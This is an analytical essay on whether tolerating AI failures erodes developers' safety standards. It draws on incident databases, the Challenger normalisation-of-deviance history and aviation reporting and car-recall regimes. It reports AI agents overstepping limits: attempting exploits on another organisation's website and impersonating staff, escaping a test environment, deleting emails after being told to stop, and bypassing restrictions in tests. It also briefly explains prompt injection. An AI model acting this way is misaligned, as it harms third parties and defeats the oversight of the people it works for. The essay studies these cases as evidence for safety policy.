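# Whether Tolerating AI Misbehaviour Lowers Developers' Standards, and What Regulators Did in Comparable Cases

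## What misbehaviour, tolerance and standards mean here

AI misbehaviour is an action by an AI system that its developer did not intend and that breaks a rule, a restriction or a reasonable expectation. Examples include a driverless car that overtakes a stopped school bus, and a software agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) that keeps deleting someone's emails after she has told it to stop. The term implies nothing about motive. It excludes misuse, where a person deliberately uses a working system to cause harm, such as by cloning a voice for a scam.

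Reports of AI failures have multiplied as companies have put the technology into cars, offices and public services, and legal consequences have been uncommon. People disagree about whether this leniency lowers the standards developers set themselves, partly because "tolerance" has more than one meaning. The word is used both when a firm ignores a fault and when an aviation authority forgives a pilot who reported one, and these may well have opposite effects on safety.

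### Incidents, near misses and accidents

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a safety rule. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a nonprofit, added a typical one in November 2026. During an evaluation run by Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models for safety, AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff. Epoch had not approved the exploit attempts and had no warning of them.

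A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. In August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic, according to the database's August *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). An accident is an incident that ends in injury, death or substantial damage. On an interstate in Indiana, a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a parked fire truck and drove into the back of it, and a woman died.

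The distinction between an incident and an accident comes from aviation and depends on the outcome. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly but an accident if the flames burn them while they do so. The fault may be identical in both cases, so an investigator could learn as much from the incident as from the accident.

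However, avoiding harm by luck is different from preventing it with safeguards. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count an event as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its own safeguard prevented the damage. The worker's quick reaction is no evidence that the first robot is safe, although both cases can seem reassuring because nobody gets hurt.

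*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus on the definition of "incident" as of July 2025. Its own definition covers both harmful events and near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves the word for actual harm in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* and calls potential harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm or near harm. An agent that bypasses an access restriction on its developer's own network without damaging anything would have broken a safety rule, but it might not count as an incident under any of these definitions.

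### Tolerance and standards

Tolerance means leaving a known failure uncorrected. It does not include declining to punish whoever reported the failure, a deliberate practice in aviation known as non-punitive reporting. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, explain that a voluntary reporting system cannot work if the prospect of fines deters people from using it. They found few systems designed for both learning and accountability.

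Tolerance by a developer's own staff affects its standards most directly, because they decide when the next version is ready. Staff tolerate a failure when they see an agent bypass a restriction but judge this harmless and release the product unchanged. Outsiders rarely see this happen.

Customers and the public tolerate a failure when they keep using the product and stop objecting. Their tolerance varies. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that people typically blame the human operator for crashes of partly automated cars. But after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, journalists asked why the company was allowed to sell a system it admitted was unfinished.

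Regulators tolerate a failure when they know about it and do nothing, whether because they lack the legal power, the staff or the will to act. An open investigation falls somewhere between tolerance and action, since it does not in itself change how a product behaves. US road safety officials opened one after Waymo's driverless cars had reportedly passed stopped school buses at least 19 times (Atherton, February 2026 *AI Incident Roundup*).

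A standard is the level of safety a developer must meet before it proceeds. Some firms set their own standards, and can change them, through safety frameworks. These are published policies on which safeguards different risks or capabilities require. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example.

Industry practice, meaning what competitors ordinarily do, is looser. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on shared capability tests. Most results on shared safety and fairness tests are missing, and of the models compared, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. Developers do run safety tests internally, so these gaps are better evidence of what the industry considers normal to disclose than of what it considers normal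 to test.

A legal duty binds a developer whatever its rivals do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. Such a duty weakens only if the law changes or the regulator does not enforce it. A developer could weaken its own threshold while the law grows stricter, so whether "standards have fallen" depends on which of the two is meant.

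Punishment and correction can also occur separately. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic language and praise for Hitler shortly after an update had relaxed its safety filters. Stanford HAI recounts that xAI removed the content and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies in response to the public backlash, but mentions no penalty. The reverse has happened with invented legal citations. Atherton's August list includes four US court cases from 2025 in which lawyers received sanctions over citations that AI had apparently made up. The penalties fell on the lawyers, and AI errors continued to appear in court filings. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated mistakes.

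### How many incidents there are

Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. A separate OECD monitor records far more incidents because it automatically gathers news articles in many languages. Its monthly total peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

More recent numbers also show an increase. The database numbers new cases in sequence, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists numbers 1153 to 1253 for August to October 2025, or 101 cases. The database added 108 cases in the following three months and 148 from May to July 2026. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828. The database had therefore added 467 cases in the less than ten months since the end of January, already well above the total for all of 2025.

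These serial numbers depend on editors' work as well as on AI failures. An editor assigns a number when a case enters the database, which can be years after the event; one case added in the winter of 2025–26 dated from 2020. Atherton describes how reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press and work backwards. As a result, at least fifteen of the 148 cases from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo. He warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

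The database also depends on what the press chooses to cover. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the database over-represents cases that grab attention or fit a current debate. Some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships, seldom occur as a single event that a journalist could report. One entry may also cover several separate harms, because newspapers often combine related cases in one story. Stanford HAI adds that coverage leans towards English-language media. The entries are allegations, and Atherton and McGregor state that the database does not independently adjudicate every factual claim.

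The OECD's monitor also depends on news articles, though the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. The OECD (2025) also observes that AI incidents have been getting more media attention while shrinking as a share of all AI news. An incident total can therefore rise while the rate of failure falls, because there is much more AI and people write much more about it. Neither total comes with a figure for how much people use these systems, which is needed to calculate a rate.

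Much of the material is misuse, which is a further problem for the question of developers' standards. Of the 148 cases from May to July 2026, Atherton placed 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence operations, 12 under synthetic sexual abuse and 12 under other abuses of privacy, identity and reputation. These make up just over half the batch, and in most of them a person used AI to deceive or humiliate someone. Only 11 cases came under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and some of those were also attacks by people. Another 18 involved robots, vehicles and other systems in the physical world.

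Near misses are probably the scarcest of all, because an event that causes no damage gives a reporter little to write about. When coders for the AI Incident Database classified 100 of its incidents, they found harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and could not tell in the other 44. The annual totals are reasonable evidence that public reports of AI harm are increasing, but weak evidence about whether developers have become more careless.

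### Who responds after an incident

Richards and colleagues used the same database to study who had reacted to each failure, and how. In March 2025 they downloaded its 962 incidents and the 4,743 reports attached to them. Since 2023 the database's editors had been tagging reports that contained a response from the developer or the deployer, the organisation using the system. They had tagged 163 reports, covering only 48 incidents.

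The editors were looking for official statements that a developer or deployer had issued on its own initiative, but only five of the 163 tagged reports were of this kind. These included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a report from the operator of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy. In these statements, the companies promised improvement but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. Other tagged reports quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist or a regulator, who often blamed a supplier or the user. When a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson replied that customers had been able to adjust it. The rest recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators.

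Incidents drew a response less often when one organisation was clearly responsible. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody could identify the developer or the deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with a response. In one case, students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. Parents organised, the police investigated and the state committed to drafting a new law. Richards and colleagues suggest that people acted because the victims had no legal recourse.

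The response also seemed to depend on who had been harmed. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, one organisation had both developed and deployed the system, and the people harmed were its users. Authorities held the organisation to account in three of these, sometimes under existing trading or data law. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial. Microsoft answered the Tay affair with a blog post, but it opened an official inquiry within a month in a case where another organisation was harmed.

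Comparisons this small can only suggest a pattern, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence on victims tentative. The tags also record public statements but not repairs, so a fault that a developer fixed quietly would not appear in the data as fixed. The study is therefore much better evidence that companies seldom explain their failures than that they seldom correct them.

### What an authority can do

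An authority can intervene in several ways. A recall is a manufacturer's duty or decision to repair, replace or withdraw a product already sold, including by software update. A civil penalty is a fine that a regulator or court imposes without a criminal conviction. A consent order is a binding settlement in which a firm accepts penalties or supervision without a trial. A grounding is an order that keeps an aircraft, or every aircraft of its type, from flying until the authority considers it safe. The Chinese city of Zhuzhou took a comparable step when it suspended Hellobike's robotaxi service after one of the vehicles struck two pedestrians in December 2025. A grounding takes the faulty product out of service and a recall is meant to fix it, but a firm can pay a civil penalty and keep selling the product unchanged.

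There are three competing views of what happens to developers' standards when authorities seldom use these powers. The first, which uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalisation of deviance", is that each failure that passes without disaster makes the next one easier to accept, until the lapse becomes the standard. The second, more optimistic view is that developers correct failures that come to light, because these embarrass them, drive customers away and show engineers what to fix. The third is that standards depend mainly on incentives, so when rivals are moving fast and penalties are small, developers settle for whatever level of safety people have got used to.

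## The view that tolerated failures lower standards

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had known for more than four years that gas was damaging the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. They had studied the damage, decided that the shuttle could still fly, and seen it return safely each time.

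People who apply the idea to AI expect developers to come to accept misbehaviour in the same way. They think this can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest, so evidence that a developer's staff are competent and sincere does not refute their view.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each booster consisted of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the heat. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original standard therefore allowed no damage to them.

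Inspectors first found damage after the second flight, in November 1981, when gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised it at the reviews before the third flight, and reviewers first took up the problem in early 1984, after flight 41-B came back with erosion on two primary rings. Thiokol had calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. With that margin of about 5%, NASA approved the next launch, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", which the designers had ruled out.

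This ruling then became a reason for later ones. In January 1985 the shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch up to then. Gas leaked past primary rings, and for the first time a backup ring showed heat damage. Thiokol warned that low temperature made such leaks more likely, but called the condition acceptable. By the time the matter reached the top-level review, an 18-page briefing had been cut to one page that left out temperature, described the risk as acceptable and cited the 1984 review.

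In April 1985, gas eroded 0.171 inches of a primary O-ring on a space shuttle booster, almost twice the calculated maximum. The ring had never sealed, and only the backup held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to block flights until engineers had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's final flight. A member of the Presidential Commission suggested to him that when the damage exceeded the expected maximum, NASA had simply decided it could tolerate more, and Mulloy agreed.

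Meanwhile, the damage became more common. The commission's table of flights lists erosion, heat damage or escaping gas in these joints after two of the first nine flights, three of the five in 1984, and nine of the ten between January 1985 and Challenger's launch.

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, argues that nobody stopped because the warnings looked less clear at the time than they do in hindsight. Some were mixed, because engineers would fix a suspected cause and then see several undamaged flights. Others were weak, such as the damage of January 1985, which followed three unusually cold nights. Engineers thought such a cold spell was unlikely to happen again.

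By mid-1985 the damage had become routine. NASA had raised the air pressure in its leak tests of the joints to make sure that the primary ring was positioned to seal, but the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that let gas reach the ring. As the test pressure rose in two steps, the share of flights with damage at the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers had expected the change to cause more erosion, so the damage reassured them that they understood the joint.

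Vaughan considered the first decision the critical one. People had expected no damage, but they found some and accepted it. Each later decision looked unremarkable compared with the one before.

### How people following the rules reached the decision

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan began her research expecting to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. In the archives, she found that NASA had followed its decision process consistently. The Thiokol engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had recommended earlier flights with the same flaw. She concluded that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct, and that people had made it by conforming to what was expected of them at work.

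The Presidential Commission faulted the managers more than Vaughan did. It found, for example, that NASA's own procedures required project managers to report a launch constraint to the next level up, and that the next level apparently never learned of this one. Vaughan's claim that managers followed every launch rule may therefore be too strong. But her theory can still hold despite some lapses, because NASA mostly accepted the erosion openly. In August 1985 headquarters received a detailed history of the erosion, along with advice that it was safe to keep flying.

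Vaughan's *System Effects* describes two conditions that kept the pattern going. The first was that NASA needed to meet its launch schedule to secure funding, which left no time for a long study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The second was structural secrecy, her term for how the way an organisation divides up its work can hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody conceals anything. Senior reviewers depended on the booster team for information, and the internal safety staff could not run their own tests. NASA did halt flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine.

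On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA's rules made it harder to argue for a delay. The forecast was far colder than for any earlier flight, and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F. NASA expected quantitative proof for every engineering recommendation, but the engineers' hastily assembled charts included data suggesting that the O-rings would hold at 30°F, and a record of damage at 75°F. NASA managers attacked the analysis, and four Thiokol managers then overruled their engineers. Vaughan points out that it makes sense to demand hard numbers from someone who wants to launch, but that a hunch should have been enough to delay.

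The managers compared only the flights that had come back with damage, which were spread across the whole range of temperatures, although data on the undamaged flights were also available. When the Presidential Commission included those flights, it found damage in the joints between segments on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. Challenger's joints were at 31°F (about −1°C).

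### Ten small concessions and 24 safe flights

Small allowances add up quickly when each review starts from the limit set by the last one. If ten reviewers in turn each raise the limit by 10%, the final limit is about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10), although no reviewer has approved an increase of more than 10%. If they had compared each request with the original limit, the second reviewer would have seen an excess of 21%, and the tenth an excess of 159%.

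This explains how a standard can move a long way without anyone noticing. It only partly fits the shuttle, because the damage of April 1985 went far beyond the predicted limit in a single step. People noticed and imposed a constraint, which they later waived.

The other source of reassurance was the shuttle's record of 24 flights without a loss. This record was some evidence of safety, so *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in calling it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. If every flight independently carries the same chance *p* of a loss, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^24. This falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%. By the usual statistical convention, 12% is therefore the upper bound on the risk per flight at 95% confidence.

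| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1% |
| 12% | 5% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

The 24 flights were good evidence that the risk was below one in four. They were almost useless for telling a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, because 24 safe flights in a row were likely at either level. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

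NASA's worse error was to count flights with damaged seals as successes, although the seals were supposed to come back undamaged. Every shuttle had returned safely, but 14 of the 23 flights whose boosters were recovered had seal damage, and the problem was getting worse. One other early flight had lost its boosters at sea. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to that of a Russian roulette player who survives one round and concludes that the next is less dangerous.

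The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. Challenger's joints were 22°F colder than on any earlier flight, so even a much longer record of flights in mild weather could not have settled whether it was safe to launch.

### The argument about AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that the organisations building AI are prone to the same drift. They take four mechanisms from earlier research on organisational failure: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Their cases are Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. They think that one mechanism stood out in each case, but that AI developers face all four at once.

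Production pressure comes from competition between a few companies and from rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues believe that this pressure has reversed the burden of proof, as it did at NASA, so that people who want to delay a release must show that it is dangerous. The pressure is clear, but their evidence for the reversal is weaker, since three of the four works they cite for it date from 2018 or earlier, before the current race to release chatbots and agents.

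Test scores and earlier releases can both give developers false assurance. When a model passes its safety tests and then causes no disaster, its developer is likely to conclude that both the model and the tests are sound. Each such release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. An AI product may run millions of times, which gives it a far longer record than the shuttle had, but that record applies only to the model that produced it. Releasing a more capable model with wider access to people's computers is more like launching the shuttle at 31°F than flying it again in mild weather. Barkett and colleagues want developers to treat past releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to produce fresh evidence of safety for each generation.

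They also point to an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and compromised another organisation's live systems. The incident is a concrete example of the danger, but whether it is also an example of normalisation depends on what OpenAI's staff accepted before and after it.

Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately and have different incentives. At Three Mile Island, operators routinely handled minor faults informally, without reporting or analysing them, so what they knew never reached anyone who could act on it. At an AI company, testers who try to provoke bad behaviour from a model may record what they find but have no power to delay its release. Several safety researchers have left leading developers and complained publicly that products came first. Barkett and colleagues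 treat these departures as evidence, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff.

Barkett and colleagues think the fourth mechanism, weakened oversight, is perhaps the most advanced. Developers write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide whether the results permit a release. The paper compares this to the 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the regulator nominally oversaw. It adds that most of the expertise needed to check leading models exists only inside the companies that build them. "Erosion" is a slightly odd word for this, because AI has never had a strong regulator, as aviation did, whose independence could weaken.

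Security researchers have noticed the same habit in the design of AI products. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay by Johann Rehberger, who finds hidden weaknesses in such products. Rehberger worries that companies treat a language model's output as reliable when they know it is not. A model does not always follow its instructions, and an attacker can redirect it through prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a web page or email that the model will read. Yet more and more products let a model act on such material. Since this usually goes well, companies relax their precautions or stop having a person check the model's actions.

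Rehberger says that these companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. This mistake is worse than NASA's, because the 12% calculation is valid only if the risk stays the same from one trial to the next. An attacker can wait until a product is popular enough to be worth attacking, so a year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody has tried very hard. Willison wondered in December 2025 whether anyone would care before prompt injection caused serious economic harm.

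### Why a field without a settled standard may drift further

The drift at NASA could be measured against the designers' expectation that there would be no erosion. Developers of AI agents often have no such reference point. Nobody has established how often an agent may ignore an instruction or work around a restriction before it is unfit for release.

Barkett and colleagues argue that in this situation current practice becomes the standard. For example, a developer's last model might have bypassed a restriction in 2% of tests and its new one in 2.2%. Reviewers could truthfully describe the new model as in line with its predecessor. If the rate rose by the same proportion with each release and reviewers said the same each time, they would be accepting a rate of more than 5% after ten releases, and no document would show that anyone had lowered a standard. Competitors might make the comparison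 even less useful, because a firm that checks its results against its rivals' can let its standards slip as theirs do.

The shuttle had some of this problem too. Its design was unprecedented, and engineers expected it to return from every flight with some damage that needed analysis, so a new problem did not stand out. Vaughan notes that phrases such as "acceptable risk" and "acceptable erosion" filled NASA's documents, and that insiders saw nothing strange in them.

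However, the lack of a settled standard also makes it harder to say that anyone has deviated. The first rule in a new field is often a guess and may be too strict. A developer that relaxes a threshold after two years of careful testing could be learning, just as an engineer might correctly find that a seal works with a scratch on it. In principle, the reasons for a change should distinguish learning from deviation, and Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether revisions to safety policies follow new safety findings or competitors' moves.

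### The objection from hindsight

Sceptics can reply that people only find this pattern after a disaster, because nobody appoints a commission to study flaws that caused no harm. Most organisations tolerate known flaws, so investigators who search the files after an accident will always find one that somebody was warned about and accepted. In ground tests of motors for the Titan rocket, on which Thiokol based its booster design, gas routinely broke through the putty to reach a single O-ring. Yet by 1984 Titan had flown more than a thousand joints without a failure, according to a contractor's memo that the Presidential Commission reproduced.

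Barkett and colleagues largely concede the point. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say such cases can show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. They accept that they have no proof of normalisation at AI developers, and that the resignations and policy changes they cite could equally come from organisations adapting under difficult conditions. They do mention a review of 33 studies from five industries, which found the same dynamics in every one. But the review covered applications of Vaughan's concept, and researchers who set out to apply a concept are likely to find it. Experiments on near misses avoid the problem, because researchers can test how people respond to a near miss without waiting for a catastrophe.

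Vaughan (2006) says in *NASA Revisited* that she predicted the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Her 1996 book ended by warning that the causes of the Challenger disaster were still present at NASA. In February 2003, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam insulation had struck its wing during launch. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applied the phrase "normalization of deviance" to both accidents.

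The prediction is less impressive than it sounds, since it had no date and the shuttle was always dangerous. The board's agreement was also not independent, because its chairman had read Vaughan's book two weeks after the accident and Vaughan drafted *History As Cause*.

The board's investigators made a comparison that provides stronger evidence. They examined other technical faults from the same years, when NASA was under the same pressures, and found that it had halted launches to fix some of them. The concept therefore does not fit every flaw that an investigator might find. The comparison also counts against any claim that drift is inevitable, because NASA corrected some faults under the same conditions that led it to tolerate others.

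### Whether knowing the theory protects developers

Unlike NASA in 1985, AI developers have heard of normalisation of deviance. They employ large safety teams, and some developers warn the public about the dangers of their own technology. Barkett and colleagues agree that the field is much more self-aware than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. But they argue that awareness does not prevent drift while the structures that cause it stay in place, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

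NASA's history after Challenger gives the reply some support. In its 1986 report, the commission told NASA plainly that it had accepted growing risks because it "got away with it last time". Vaughan describes a serious response, in which NASA began tracking every anomaly over time and brought engineers into all levels of its launch reviews. NASA also created the safety office the commission had asked for, but gave it no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in the agency, who were still funded by the activities they were supposed to check. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost Columbia in much the same way.

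This is an imperfect test of whether the theory helps those who know it. Many organisations consulted Vaughan after her book came out, and a nuclear submarine programme used it to improve safety, but she told the investigators that "NASA never called". After the Columbia accident, a senior NASA official at first assured her that the two disasters had nothing in common. AI developers may make better use of what they know. But NASA's experience does suggest that a warning achieves little if the people responsible for safety still depend on those they are meant to restrain. Barkett and colleagues therefore want developers' safety staff to report outside the chain of command that sets release dates, and to be able to stop a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship.

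## The view that visible failures bring correction

NASA runs a scheme that supports the view that visible failures bring correction, although its shuttle programme is the standard example of an organisation getting used to a fault. Since 1976 the scheme has collected reports from pilots and others who admit to mistakes, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, waives the penalty for many of those mistakes. American airspace is among the safest in the world, so leniency does not have to lower standards.

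People who take this view argue that an industry learns more when it does not punish those who report failures. They also argue that visible failures alarm the public, which pushes companies and governments to act before something much worse happens. In both cases they expect someone to fix the fault, so neither argument justifies leaving a known fault alone.

### How aviation collects admissions of error

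Anyone can send a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. In one report, a co-pilot flying to San Diego said the captain had pulled up sharply to avoid a navy jet. The two aircraft passed within about 100 feet of each other, according to Houston, McClure and Crowe, journalists who took part in a review of more than 150,000 such reports.

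The reports go to NASA because it has no power to punish anyone. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that people report more freely when a third party handles the raw information. NASA stamps the time on the part of each form that identifies the sender, returns it as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It employs active and retired pilots, and retired controllers and mechanics, to work on the reports. It alerts the FAA to urgent hazards without naming anyone, and publishes its findings.

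In return, the sender gets a limited immunity. The FAA may not use the report as evidence against anyone. If it learns of the violation in another way, it can still put a violation on record, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
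- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the point when they should have known about it.

NASA also forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. A pilot who enters restricted airspace can avoid a penalty by reporting it only if it was a mistake.

The scheme gives the regulator information it would otherwise lack. FAA officials told congressional investigators that they would not have known about 95% of the incidents reported through NASA's system and a related one run by the airlines.

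But collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone acts on them. Houston and colleagues found that NASA had only enough money to enter about a fifth of the reports in its database, although a study funded by the FAA had recommended processing at least 40%. NASA issued more than 2,600 safety alerts between 2000 and August 2010, about one per working day, but these did not always lead to changes. Congress's auditors also faulted the FAA for not using the data to spot national trends. The FAA replied that the reports were subjective and that it could not investigate anonymous ones. Anonymity encourages people to report, but it also makes it harder for the regulator to follow up.

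### Just culture and the FAA's compliance policy

Such schemes rest on the principle of "just culture", under which an organisation does not punish people for honest mistakes but still holds them responsible for reckless or deliberate acts. Aviation Week's *Checklist*, a summary of FAA policy, distinguishes accountability, which involves accepting responsibility and looking ahead, from blame, which involves punishing what has already happened.

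In 2015 the FAA applied this principle to violations in general, including those its own inspectors discover. Under its Compliance Program, if a pilot or airline is willing and able to comply, an inspector can agree a fix with them, such as counselling, training or a change of procedure. *Aviation Safety* (2020), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, explains that inspectors must still refer a case for legal enforcement if the conduct was intentional or reckless, if it created an unacceptable risk, or if the offender did not complete an agreed fix. They may also refer repeated violations.

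One industry association told the auditors about a pilot who had taxied across a line where aircraft must stop before a runway. The pilot explained the error to an inspector and sought extra training. The association said that before 2015 the inspector would have suspended the pilot's certificate, and that the pilot might never have received the training.

Seven FAA offices closed 9,079 enforcement actions in the 2012 financial year and 2,661 in 2019, a drop of 71%. Most of the drop was in administrative actions such as warning letters, which fell from more than 6,000 a year to fewer than 2,000. Legal actions such as fines and suspensions fell only slightly. The median fine stayed at roughly $5,000 to $6,000, and the median suspension rose from 60 days to 90. The FAA had mostly replaced warnings with agreed fixes and kept penalties for serious cases, so its policy is weak evidence that an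 industry can do without punishment.

### Whether agreed fixes work

Officials in 5 of 7 FAA field offices told GAO that the policy had improved compliance, and 8 of 13 industry associations and other organisations considered it effective. FAA officials gave examples of firms that no longer felt they had to hide things. One airline reported many cases of staff installing the wrong part in an aircraft. The FAA and the airline traced some of these to an overly complicated parts catalogue, and after they dealt with it, the airline reported fewer such mistakes.

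These opinions come from the agency that designed the policy and from an industry that faces fewer formal cases under it. FAA officials also pointed to a continuing fall in deaths, but that fall began before the policy changed in 2015, so it is hard to attribute to the change. GAO concluded that the FAA did not know whether the policy was improving safety because the agency had never evaluated it. Three of the eight responsible offices had no plans to evaluate it, one of them because it had not been told to.

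The Transportation Department's inspector general found cases where the policy failed. One airline's maintenance provider left required inspections incomplete for 20 months, even though FAA inspectors had taken compliance actions over the problem. FAA guidance called for a tougher response when a firm was unwilling or unable to fix a problem, but the agency did not pursue one. The agency thus tolerated an uncorrected fault under a policy meant to spare people punishment. The inspector general criticised the FAA's handling of Southwest Airlines on similar grounds.

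The inspector general also suggested that the FAA consider the outcome of an unintentional mistake when deciding whether to penalise it. The FAA refused, according to Broderick in *FAA To Enhance Compliance Program Management, Analysis*. Its position is reasonable if the purpose is to learn, because the agency can learn as much from an incident as from an accident.

By May 2025 the FAA had completed four annual assessments of the policy, and GAO accepted that this met its recommendation. But the FAA reported the results internally. One of its goals was for firms to correct violations that come to light, which matters but is different from reducing accidents. The public evidence that the policy works is still largely testimony from the people involved.

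### Voluntary and forced car recalls

Researchers have tested the learning argument more systematically in the car industry. Before *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004), theorists disagreed about whether firms learn better when they choose to act or when they are ordered to. Some expected firms that chose to act to be more committed and to analyse the problem more carefully, while firms under orders would become defensive. Others thought firms need an outside shock to overcome their inertia.

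Haunschild and Rhee studied all recalls between 1966 and 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States. They estimated how voluntary and forced recalls affected each maker's later recall rate. Voluntary recalls reduced later forced recalls by more than forced recalls did. They found that this was partly because firms learned less deeply from forced recalls. The effect differed between makers with a broad range of cars and specialists.

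This supports the idea that firms learn more from faults they choose to correct. But the study compares two kinds of correction, so it provides little evidence about what happens when nobody corrects a fault. Its measure is also ambiguous, because a maker with fewer forced recalls might be building safer cars or only be better at acting before the regulator does. The regulator could order a recall throughout most of this period, so a "voluntary" recall was often one that a firm began before the regulator acted.

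Other research suggests carmakers do not always recall defective cars promptly. The University of Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business describes a study of 3,117 car recalls between 1966 and 2013 that found recalls came in clusters. The researchers suggest this may explain why some firms delay a recall after learning of a serious defect. A firm that waits for a rival to issue a recall first presumably attracts less attention.

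Publicity also seems to matter. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm’s Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that news coverage affected manufacturers' decisions about voluntary recalls, but only for severe defects. It had no such effect on forced recalls. This difference would be expected if managers respond to public attention.

### Small incidents as warning shots

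People who worry about AI catastrophe use the term "warning shot" for an incident that could alert the world to the danger. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines it as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", meaning that an AI system visibly pursues something its developers did not intend, but without threatening humanity's survival. It also notes that early arguments about AI risk often assumed there would be no such warning, and that this assumption now looks less likely to hold.

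Many of these people expect governments to act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. A more hopeful argument is that smaller incidents can be enough, because most people have paid little attention to the danger rather than considered and dismissed it. Even an incident that kills nobody can get their attention, and concern grows as incidents and expert warnings accumulate. Politicians also have an unusual motive to act early, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Supporters of this argument compare AI to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one.

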